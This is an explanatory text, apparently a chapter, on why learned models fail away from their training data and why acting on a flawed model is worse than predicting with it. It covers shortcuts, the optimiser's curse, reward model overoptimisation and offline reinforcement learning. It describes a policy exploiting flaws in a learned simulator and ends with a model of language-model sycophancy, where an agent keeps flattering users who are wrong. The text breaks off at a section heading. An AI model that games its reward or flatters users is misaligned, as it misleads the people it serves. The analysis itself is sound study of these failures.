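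Some networks do not grow more confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds to inputs near a particular training example, and its response fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the network gives all classes about the same probability. Growing confidence therefore comes from extrapolating in straight lines, not from learning itself.

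The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. A sensor reading may do that, but the brightness of a pixel has a maximum, and most of the multiplied noise images were no longer valid images. On valid images, the CIFAR-10 network tested by Hein and colleagues was less confident when the images were unfamiliar. Its average confidence was 95 per cent on new photographs of the familiar kind, 80 per cent on house numbers and 83 per cent on noise. Even 80 per cent is far too high for house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The exception was noise that they had adjusted to raise the network's confidence, which averaged 100 per cent on those images.

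### Drift towards an average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern behind this fall in confidence. As images or texts become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards one constant answer. This is roughly the answer that would have done best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

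c* = the c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

where L is the loss and the yᵢ are the correct answers in the N training examples. With squared error, c* is the average answer. For a classifier it is the frequency of each class, so a network trained on ten equally common classes drifts towards 10 per cent for each.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. They trained some networks on photographs and tested them on sketches, and tested others on blurred faces, skin images from another country or product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small separate classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the main network's outputs were to c*. The trend held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks.

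Their explanation is that, after training, the weights of each layer respond strongly to only a few patterns, those found in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so the signal weakens with each layer. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input and on their own produce an output close to c*. Kang and colleagues measured each of these steps in trained networks and proved a version of the argument for simplified ones.

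The drift is consistent with the theorem about growing confidence because the two involve different ways of leaving the training data. Scaling up an input strengthens its pattern without changing it, so the units respond more strongly and the scores continue along their straight lines. A sketch or a blurred face replaces the familiar pattern with one that the units respond to weakly. One would therefore expect the scores to follow straight lines when a pressure gauge shows ten times its usual reading, and to drift when a camera records an unfamiliar kind of object.

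Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when this drift occurs, and they report exceptions. Images that an attacker has altered to fool a network produce stronger signals than normal images do. A network that estimated people's ages drifted towards c* when the photographs were blurred, but moved away from it when they contained random bright and dark specks. It gave higher ages to more heavily speckled faces, perhaps because the specks resembled wrinkles in texture.

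Even when drift does occur, it is safe only if the constant answer is cautious. Suppose a network estimates a car's braking distance from camera images, and its training data come from speeds between 5 and 10 m/s, with an average braking distance of 4.1 m. If the network drifts towards this figure on an unfamiliar motorway, the car will follow much too closely. Similarly, a network trained on data in which 99 out of 100 patients are healthy will tend to label an unfamiliar scan "healthy" with 99 per cent confidence.

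Designers can sometimes choose an objective that makes the constant answer cautious. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 points and declining to answer scored 0. One system used a network to predict the score for each option, then chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten classes, a random guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so a network that drifts towards average values will decline to answer. An ordinary classifier drifts towards the class frequencies but still names a class, because it has learned only to name the most likely one. The two systems scored similarly on familiar images. On unfamiliar ones, the system that could decline did so more and more often, while the classifier always gave a label and scored much lower.

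### Underspecification

Training begins with random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give two different networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Underspecification can cause harm because these predictors often behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

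D'Amour and colleagues give one example that involves no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people infect others, and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from the case numbers. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population will be infected with the first disease, compared with less than 5 per cent for the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the model class included the true model, but the starting point of the fitting procedure still determined which epidemic it predicted.

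To test for the same problem in neural networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all random choices in training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting weights for the last stage. They then stress-tested all of these networks on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

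| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary images, but the differences between copies of ResNet-50 were more than twenty times as large on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted accuracy on distorted ones, so an engineer who kept the copy with the best standard score would in effect be picking at random for performance on distorted images. A copy that handled one distortion well also did not reliably handle another.

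The spread between copies matters more to the argument than the fall in average performance. If distorted images were just harder, or if the training data favoured a wrong answer, all copies should do worse by about the same amount. Large differences between them show that the training data did not determine how the copies would handle distorted images.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in systems closer to real use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test. Two of them had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its copies varied in accuracy between skin types,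 but for most types chance could explain the variation.

### Shortcuts

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong answer. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct output in the training data without having the right connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that the source of a chest X-ray could be a shortcut. They collected 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2 per cent from the NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana.

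They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals in the training data. The AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure was higher because it included comparisons between a sick patient at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other, and a system can get most of these right by recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and gave every Mount Sinai patient a higher score than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

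Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most parts of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

The best evidence that the pneumonia networks used this information comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied each hospital's pneumonia rate in the training data. They built several training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, which made the hospital a better predictor of pneumonia,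 the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The 95 per cent interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Performance was significantly lower at a new hospital in only three of the five comparisons that used the original data, and networks trained on a single hospital's images did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

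This differs from underspecification, although both can lead a network to score well on tests and perform badly in use. In the pneumonia data, knowing which hospital an image came from helped to predict the diagnosis, so the network with the best score had to use that information. Retraining with a new seed or adding a million more images from the same two hospitals would probably not remove the shortcut. Balancing the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals did remove the advantage of using it.

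Testing a network at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could do well in tests at every hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who have no tube yet.

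Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources but performed poorly on those from new ones. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 even on a second group of patients from the same institution, many from a later period.

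### Larger networks and broader data

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Comparing ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network trained on much broader data, gives an early indication of what changes with scale. BiT was right about twice as often on ObjectNet and almost three times as often on pixelated images. But its copies still differed far more on most stress tests than on ordinary images, and on three of the five stress tests they differed more than the copies of ResNet-50 did.

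*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) finds the same pattern in speech recognition systems that differ in their training seed. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 per cent of the average error rate on easy recordings of the kind used in training, 4.7 per cent on harder recordings of the same kind, and 18.6 per cent on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. Difficulty explains part of this rise, but the paper attributes most of it to the change of source. In a system with a component four times as large, the spread was 0.06 on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice, though this result comes from only three seeds.

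Seeds also matter for language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Models trained with different seeds were fairly similar in their ability to predict the next token in ordinary text, but their accuracy on benchmark tests varied greatly. This was true even when the order of the training data was fixed and only the starting weights differed.

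Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also have difficulty extrapolating. *SSA* (2025) reports experiments in which transformers had to work out a linear function from a few example points. They did this well for functions like those in training. When the test functions came from a wider range, the error rose sharply in every version tested, although the correct answer was always a straight line.

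## Why is acting on a wrong model worse than predicting with it?

When engineers test a system's predictions, the test cases don't depend on those predictions, so overestimates and underestimates both turn up and partly cancel out. A system that acts on its predictions chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, and that prediction can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates its reward.

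Suppose an agent must choose among 100 actions, all truly worth 0 points. Its estimate of each action's value has an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, and about two thirds of them are within 1 point of the truth. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is about 2.5 on average, so it expects about 2.5 points and gets 0. This overestimate grows with the number of actions the agent compares, averaging about 3.2 points for 1,000 actions and 4.9 for a million.

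### The optimiser's curse

*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing this effect in 2006 under the name of the optimiser's curse. It doesn't require any bias in the individual estimates. Let r(a) be the true value of action a and r̂(a) an unbiased estimate of it. Let a* be the action that is truly best and â the one with the highest estimate. Then, on average over the errors,

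E[r̂(â)] ≥ E[r̂(a*)] = r(a*) ≥ E[r(â)]

The first step holds because no action has a higher estimate than â, the second because the estimates are unbiased, and the third because no action is truly better than a*. So, on average, the agent expects at least as much as it gets. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions that minimise an average loss over past data.

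The effect occurs when companies test many changes to a product and launch the ones that scored best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that the measured benefits of changes selected this way are often too high. They correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the range that all the experiments together make plausible.

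With 100 equally good and equally well-studied actions, the curse causes only disappointment. It affects which action the agent chooses when the agent knows some actions better than others. Suppose the agent has studied 90 of the actions well, giving estimates with a standard error of 0.1, and has barely studied the other 10, giving estimates with a standard error of 2. All 100 are still worth 0. The highest estimate among the 90 will be about 0.25 and the highest among the 10 about 3.1, so the agent picks a barely studied action 99.7 per cent of the time.

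The average size of this agent's errors over all 100 actions is 0.23 points, so a test of its predictions would look reassuring, but its error for the action it picks is more than ten times as large. If the 90 well-studied actions were truly worth 1 point each, the agent would still pick one of the other 10 about 95 per cent of the time, and lose a point by doing so.

### Flaws in a learned simulator

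An agent that practises in a simulator compares far more than 100 options. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural-network simulator learned from a video game. In this game, a scenario from *Doom*, monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

The training data came from 10,000 games played with random moves. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, given the player's move. Ha and Schmidhuber then searched for a policy that survived as long as possible in these predictions. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers.

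In early experiments, the search found a policy whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy's movements made it disappear. No moves in the real game have these effects. The objective was correct, since Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the policy to survive in the game. The failure therefore passes the perfect-beliefs test, because the trick would have earned nothing in an accurate simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations far from the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong. Their policy also had access to the simulator's internal state, not just the picture, which made flaws easier to find.

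They then varied the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are, and trained a new policy at each value.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves score 210 in the real game, so the policy with a nearly perfect score in the simulator had learned nothing useful. But the result at temperature 0.10 is weak evidence that the policy exploited the simulator, because the simulated monsters never fire at that temperature, whatever the player does, and almost any policy would score well. The disappearing fireballs are better evidence, although Ha and Schmidhuber describe them without counting them. The results at higher temperatures also fit exploitation, because a trick that depends on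 an exact response from the simulator works less often when responses are noisy. At 1.15, the policy did better in the real game than in the simulator. The policy trained at 1.30 averaged less in the real game than the 1.15 policy, but its scores varied much less from game to game.

More accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to better choices. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cites a finding that a simulator's next-step accuracy need not correlate with how well an agent using it performs. An error matters only if it changes the agent's choice. If a model overrates every action by 5 points, the agent still picks the best one, but an error of half a point on a single action can make it pick a worse one.

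### Values for actions nobody took

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions, without trying new ones. Many methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. From each recorded step they update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The record supplies s, a, r and s′. But the maximum runs over every possible next action a′, including actions that nobody took in s′. For these the network has to extrapolate. The maximum tends to select the most overrated of them, and the update copies the overestimate into the value of the previous action, from which it spreads to still earlier ones.

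Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. The true value of staying upright forever is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If the maximum overestimates the next value by 1 point at every update, the estimate settles at 199. If it overestimates the next value by 2 per cent, each update multiplies the old estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and the estimate grows without limit.

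Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error and demonstrate it on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one experiment, they trained two agents with the same learning method on the same data for a million time steps. One agent produced the data by controlling the robot, while the other learned from that data without controlling the robot. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable.

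Both agents learned from the same data, so a general shortage of data cannot explain the difference. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried that action, and the disappointing result was added to the data. The second agent overrated different actions, and the data contained nothing to correct those errors.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that better data did not help. They trained an offline agent on a million steps from an expert policy. The agent could have copied the expert, but it soon began choosing actions that the expert had never taken, and it failed to learn the task. Training on a dataset with much more varied actions also led to unstable value estimates and poor performance.

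Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to restrict which actions the agent can choose. One network learns to propose actions that resemble those in the data for the current situation, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest value. On all their tasks, this agent matched or outperformed the policy that had produced the data. It did much better than that policy in one task where the policy had acted at random 30 per cent of the time. They also proved that, in a deterministic environment, the data give a policy's exact value for every possible reward if and only if the policy takes only recorded actions.

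### Low average error and high regret

One might hope that a model with a low enough average error would be safe to maximise. Whether it is depends on where the errors are. By the same reasoning as before, the regret of taking the action with the highest estimate satisfies

r(a*) − r(â) ≤ [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)]

The first bracket is how much the model underestimates the value of the best action, and the second is how much it overestimates the value of the chosen one. Neither bracket includes the average error over all actions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) therefore bounds the regret of this way of choosing by the largest error over all actions under consideration.

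For example, in best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a question, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one worthless response, which it scores 1. If the language model writes this response once in 10,000 tries, the mean squared error is 1/10,000, and the typical error is its square root, 0.01. With N = 10, the bad response is among the candidates 0.1 per cent of the time. With N = 10,000, it is among them 63 per cent of the time, and it beats any response that scores less than 1.

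Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that no method of choosing can fully escape this problem. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the responses that the language model normally writes. Let C measure how rare the good responses are; if there is a single best response with probability p, then C = 1/p. For any method, there is a case in which

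regret ≥ ¼ √(C · ε²)

With a typical error of 0.01 and a best response that occurs once in 10,000 tries, the regret can be at least 0.25, which is 25 times the typical error. This is a worst case, and real reward models may make their errors where they do less harm. Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a certain point.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this decline with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. The true reward was whether the answer was correct, so a vague standard of quality cannot explain the decline.

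The same thing happens if the reward model guides training instead of selecting among finished responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model labelled the data used to train a second reward model, so the true reward could always be measured. As training against the learned reward continued, the true reward first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. Larger language models performed better overall but showed very similar amounts of over-optimisation.

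### Small mistakes in unfamiliar places

An imitator learns to copy an expert's actions and doesn't search for the highest predicted reward, so the optimiser's curse need not apply. But its actions still determine which situations it faces next. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver, which show the road only from the middle of the lane. If the car makes a small error and drifts towards the verge, it faces a view that its training data don't cover, so it is more likely to make another error.

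Let ε be the probability that the imitator errs at each step while it is in situations familiar to the expert, and let H be the number of steps. In the worst case a single error leaves the imitator lost for the rest of the task. An error at step t then spoils the H − t steps that follow, and adding this up over all t gives about εH²/2 bad steps. The bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 has the same form:

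extra cost ≤ εH²

where each bad step costs at most 1. Suppose the car errs once in 10,000 steps and never recovers. It can expect half a bad step in a drive of 100 steps and about 48 in a drive of 1,000. If it made the same predictions on recordings, where an error has no effect on the next picture, the numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, confirm that this bound is tight for some tasks, but argue that it makes imitation look harder than it is. The quadratic growth comes from treating ε as fixed. A longer recording also contains more information about the expert, so ε may shrink as H grows. They analyse imitators that maximise the logarithm of the probability given to the expert's actions. If the expert's choices involve no chance and the imitator applies the same learned rule at every step, the regret is at most about

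R · ln|Π| / n

where n is the number of recordings, |Π| is the number of policies in the class and R is the highest possible total reward. The horizon H does not appear, though R may itself grow with it. The standard earlier analysis had an additional factor of H. In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

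Their main result assumes that the policy class contains the expert's policy. This assumption can fail because the expert relied on something the imitator cannot observe, or because a small network has to imitate a large one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the dependence on H then returns. Even when the class contains a policy that stays close to the expert over the whole task, the usual training can select another whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor proportional to H, and more recordings do not remove this factor.

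In the simplest version of the failure, the penalty's sensitivity to outliers makes training reject an otherwise excellent policy. If the policy gives zero probability to something the expert occasionally does, its penalty is infinite. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different method could avoid the growth with H, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. They also prove that any method that adds up a separate penalty for each step, as language model training does for each token, must have a factor that grows with H.

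Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder still, because the imitator almost never reproduces the expert's action exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which the imitator's error grows exponentially with H. An error of 1 mm that grows by 10 per cent at each step becomes 12 cm after 50 steps and 14 m after 100.

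This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody intervenes. The proof uses two possible worlds that need opposite corrections. The expert knows which world it is in and stays on course, so recordings of it don't show how to get back on course. An imitator that learns a correction suited to one world will push itself further off course in the other. In a simulation of such a task, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy.

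The result applies to imitators whose action is a smooth function of the current situation, possibly with the same amount of random noise everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues got smaller errors from diffusion policies, which produce more complex random actions. Committing to sequences of four or eight actions at a time, a common practice in robotics, reduced the errors further. Sufficiently varied expert data also prevent errors from growing exponentially. If the system is unstable, however, in some tasks no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can avoid exponential growth. The proofs construct these tasks as worst cases, and ordinary tasks need not behave like them. One example is the two-legged walker of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions.

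The older remedy is to let the imitator act and have the expert label the situations it reaches. With Dagger, an algorithm that does this, the extra loss grows only in proportion to H if a single mistake is easy to correct. The remedy requires an expert available during training and a place where the imitator can safely make mistakes.

### Pessimism

The main reply to the optimiser's curse is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty before choosing. The agent gives each action the score

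s(a) = r̂(a) − k · u(a)

where u(a) is the standard error of the estimate and k sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO, a method for offline reinforcement learning, applies this inside a learned simulator by lowering the reward of each simulated step according to how uncertain the prediction is. A policy that leaves the data then has to earn enough to pay for the uncertainty it meets there.

Suppose the penalty is large enough to cover the error of every estimate. Then s(a) is never above the true value r(a), and never more than 2k·u(a) below it. Let ã be the action with the highest score. For any other action a,

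r(a) − r(ã) ≤ r(a) − s(ã) ≤ r(a) − s(a) ≤ 2k · u(a)

The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best of the actions it knows well, no matter how wrong its estimates for the others are. *Pointwise or Pairwise* proves a related bound for a pessimistic policy. That bound depends on how well the data cover the good policy, not on the largest error anywhere.

In the example with 90 well-studied and 10 barely studied actions, the penalty makes the agent less likely to choose a barely studied action, even when that action is good. To measure how much the agent loses this way, suppose that one of the 10 barely studied actions is truly worth 3 points and every other action is worth 0.

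| Strength of the penalty, k | Picks a barely studied action (all worth 0) | Picks the action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 51% |
| 1 | 78% | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 7% |

With k = 3, the agent almost never takes a poorly understood action without good reason, but it misses the valuable one 93 per cent of the time and can never learn from a fixed record what it missed. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If some of the barely studied actions could destroy the robot, missing out on 3 points is a small loss by comparison.

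Yu and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on the school mathematics problems. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on typical responses. The network was accurate only on responses like those in its training data, so they used its error on a new response as u. With the penalty, accuracy on the problems peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at N = 512, compared with 71.5 per cent without it.

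Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response gave 80.3 per cent at N = 512, which weakens this as evidence for combining reward and caution. On the harder reasoning problems, it gave 22.1 per cent, twice the 11.0 per cent of the combined score. The reward model was evidently so poor a guide on those problems that giving it any weight did harm. The experiments also used only one small language model.

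Other methods penalise distance from familiar behaviour as a whole. Huang and colleagues designed one that provably does not deteriorate as N grows, though Yu and colleagues object that it can reject responses that are unusual but better. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a simpler penalty on KL divergence raised the learned reward at a given distance from the original policy but did not measurably improve the true reward.

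Pessimism fails when the agent's estimates of its uncertainty are wrong. Suppose k = 3 and the agent mistakenly believes that it has studied one of the 10 barely known actions well. The penalty for that action is then 0.3 instead of 6, and the agent picks it about 45 per cent of the time. One wrong estimate among 100 removes most of the protection because the agent now favours actions whose uncertainty it underestimates.

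A mis-specified model can make this mistake everywhere outside its data. After 10,000 slow stops, the car that could learn only straight lines had a 95 per cent interval of ±0.16 m for its braking distance at 30 m/s. A safety margin of three standard errors would add only about 0.24 m to a prediction that was 35 m too short. Pessimism also doesn't help the system choose when all its actions are equally uncertain, as they may be for a car already sliding on ice.

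Wang and colleagues report that unreliable uncertainty estimates are also a problem in practice. They cite COMBO, a later method for offline reinforcement learning, whose developers found settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were poor enough to hurt performance. Good calibration on average would not solve the problem, because the agent acts only on the predictions it ranks highest, and those may be less reliable than the rest.

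According to the same survey, the evidence that planning exposes agents to their models' errors comes mainly from task scores and simulated safety penalties. Few of the experiments it examines measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the danger of the plans the agent then selects. Studies of real machines often record a failure but not what the model predicted or which alternatives were compared. If a robot hits an obstacle, the record may not show whether the model predicted a clear path, the planner failed to act on a warning or the brakes responded too late.

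## How can a learner's own choices keep its model wrong?

The ice-cream seller believes that nobody buys ice cream in the rain, so she stays at home on rainy days. Her notes contain no rainy days, so she could keep them for fifty years without finding out whether she is right. A learner that acts for itself keeps getting new data, but only about the actions it takes, and it chooses those actions using its current model. It tries a bad action if the model overrates it, and sees the result, but it avoids any good action that the model makes look bad, so that mistake can last forever.

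### Berk-Nash equilibrium

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, by the economists Esponda and Pouzo (2014), describes where this process can end. An agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its actions are the best ones according to its belief, and its belief is the one in its model class that best fits the results of those actions. The name combines Berk's 1966 result, that learning settles on the least wrong model in a class, with the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which everyone acts optimally on correct beliefs.

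Let σ(a) be how often the agent takes action a, Q(y|a) the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y|a) the probability that candidate model θ gives it. The misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) · D( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

where the sum runs over all actions and D is the KL divergence. The behaviour σ is an equilibrium if there is a belief μ, which assigns probabilities to the candidates, such that

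1. every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest expected reward under μ, and
2. μ gives probability only to candidates θ that minimise K(σ, θ).

This is the earlier formula for the least wrong model, except that it weights errors by how often the agent takes each action instead of by the training distribution, so errors about actions the agent never takes don't count. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a Bayesian learner's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind.

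The second condition requires only the best available fit, which may still be poor. In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 for her product. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so she earns 68 or 20. She assumes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside the ranges she considers possible.

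If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line predicts 10 sales at the high price. That would earn 100, so she switches. If she always charges 10, every line that fits her sales predicts that the low price would earn more, so she switches back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 10 once in every 36 times and believes that both prices earn about 67. She tries both prices forever and never learns that one earns more than three times as much as the other.

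Her data contradict her model, since she expects between 6 and 7 sales at the high price and gets 2, but no model in her class fits better. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a stricter condition, under which the belief must match the observed results of every action the agent takes. The ice-cream seller who stays at home in the rain can meet this condition, because her model may be exactly right about dry days. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends Berk-Nash equilibrium to tasks with many steps, in which an agent's actions also determine which situations it sees.

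### A model of flattery

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu and colleagues apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. When a user says something false, the agent can flatter the user by agreeing or be honest by correcting the statement. Its objective is to win approval for its answer. Let p and q be the true approval rates for flattery and honesty. The agent's model has only one adjustable number, θ. In this model, flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the model cannot represent people who mostly approve of both.

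As an illustration, suppose that p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, so honesty pays better, and that the agent has given 90 flattering answers and 10 honest ones. People approved of 54 of the flattering answers, which count in favour of θ. They disapproved of one honest answer, which also counts in favour of θ, because the model treats a dislike of honesty as a taste for flattery. That makes 55 out of 100, so the best fit is θ = 0.55. In general, an agent that flatters a share π of the time arrives at

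θ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − q)

The agent flatters if θ is above ½. With these approval rates, θ = 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π), which is above ½ when π is above 0.8. So an agent that has flattered more than 80 per cent of the time keeps flattering. Its share of flattery approaches 100 per cent, and θ approaches 0.6.

By then the agent correctly predicts that 60 per cent of its flattering answers will win approval. It also predicts that only 40 per cent of honest answers would, when the true figure is 90 per cent, but it no longer gives honest answers and so gets no evidence of the error. An agent that began with honest answers would arrive at θ = 0.1, and its predictions would also match everything it sees, but it would win 90 approvals per 100 answers rather than the flatterer's 60.

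Occasional honest answers would not correct the flatterer's model. If it answered honestly every tenth time, people would approve of nine out of ten of the honest answers, but the best fit would still be θ = 0.55. An agent with a separate estimate for each action could also keep flattering if it started with a low estimate for honesty and never tried it, but a few honest answers would correct that estimate. Exploration can therefore make up for missing data, but it does not help an agent whose model class cannot represent what it finds.

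Xu and colleagues worked out the long-run behaviour for every combination of p and q. The table applies their result to four examples.

| Approval of flattery, p | Approval of honesty, q | Agent with one number | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Flattery or honesty, depending on its past | Honesty |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Honesty | Honesty |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | No stable choice | Honesty |
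| 0.6 | 0.3 | Flattery | Flattery |

When people dislike both answers, steady flattery leads to θ = 0.2, which makes honesty look better, and steady honesty leads to θ = 0.6, which makes flattery look better. An agent that learns only from its recent answers will therefore keep switching between flattery and honesty. In the last row, the objective is at fault. Approval itself favours flattery there, so a better model would not change the agent's behaviour.

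### Tests on six language models

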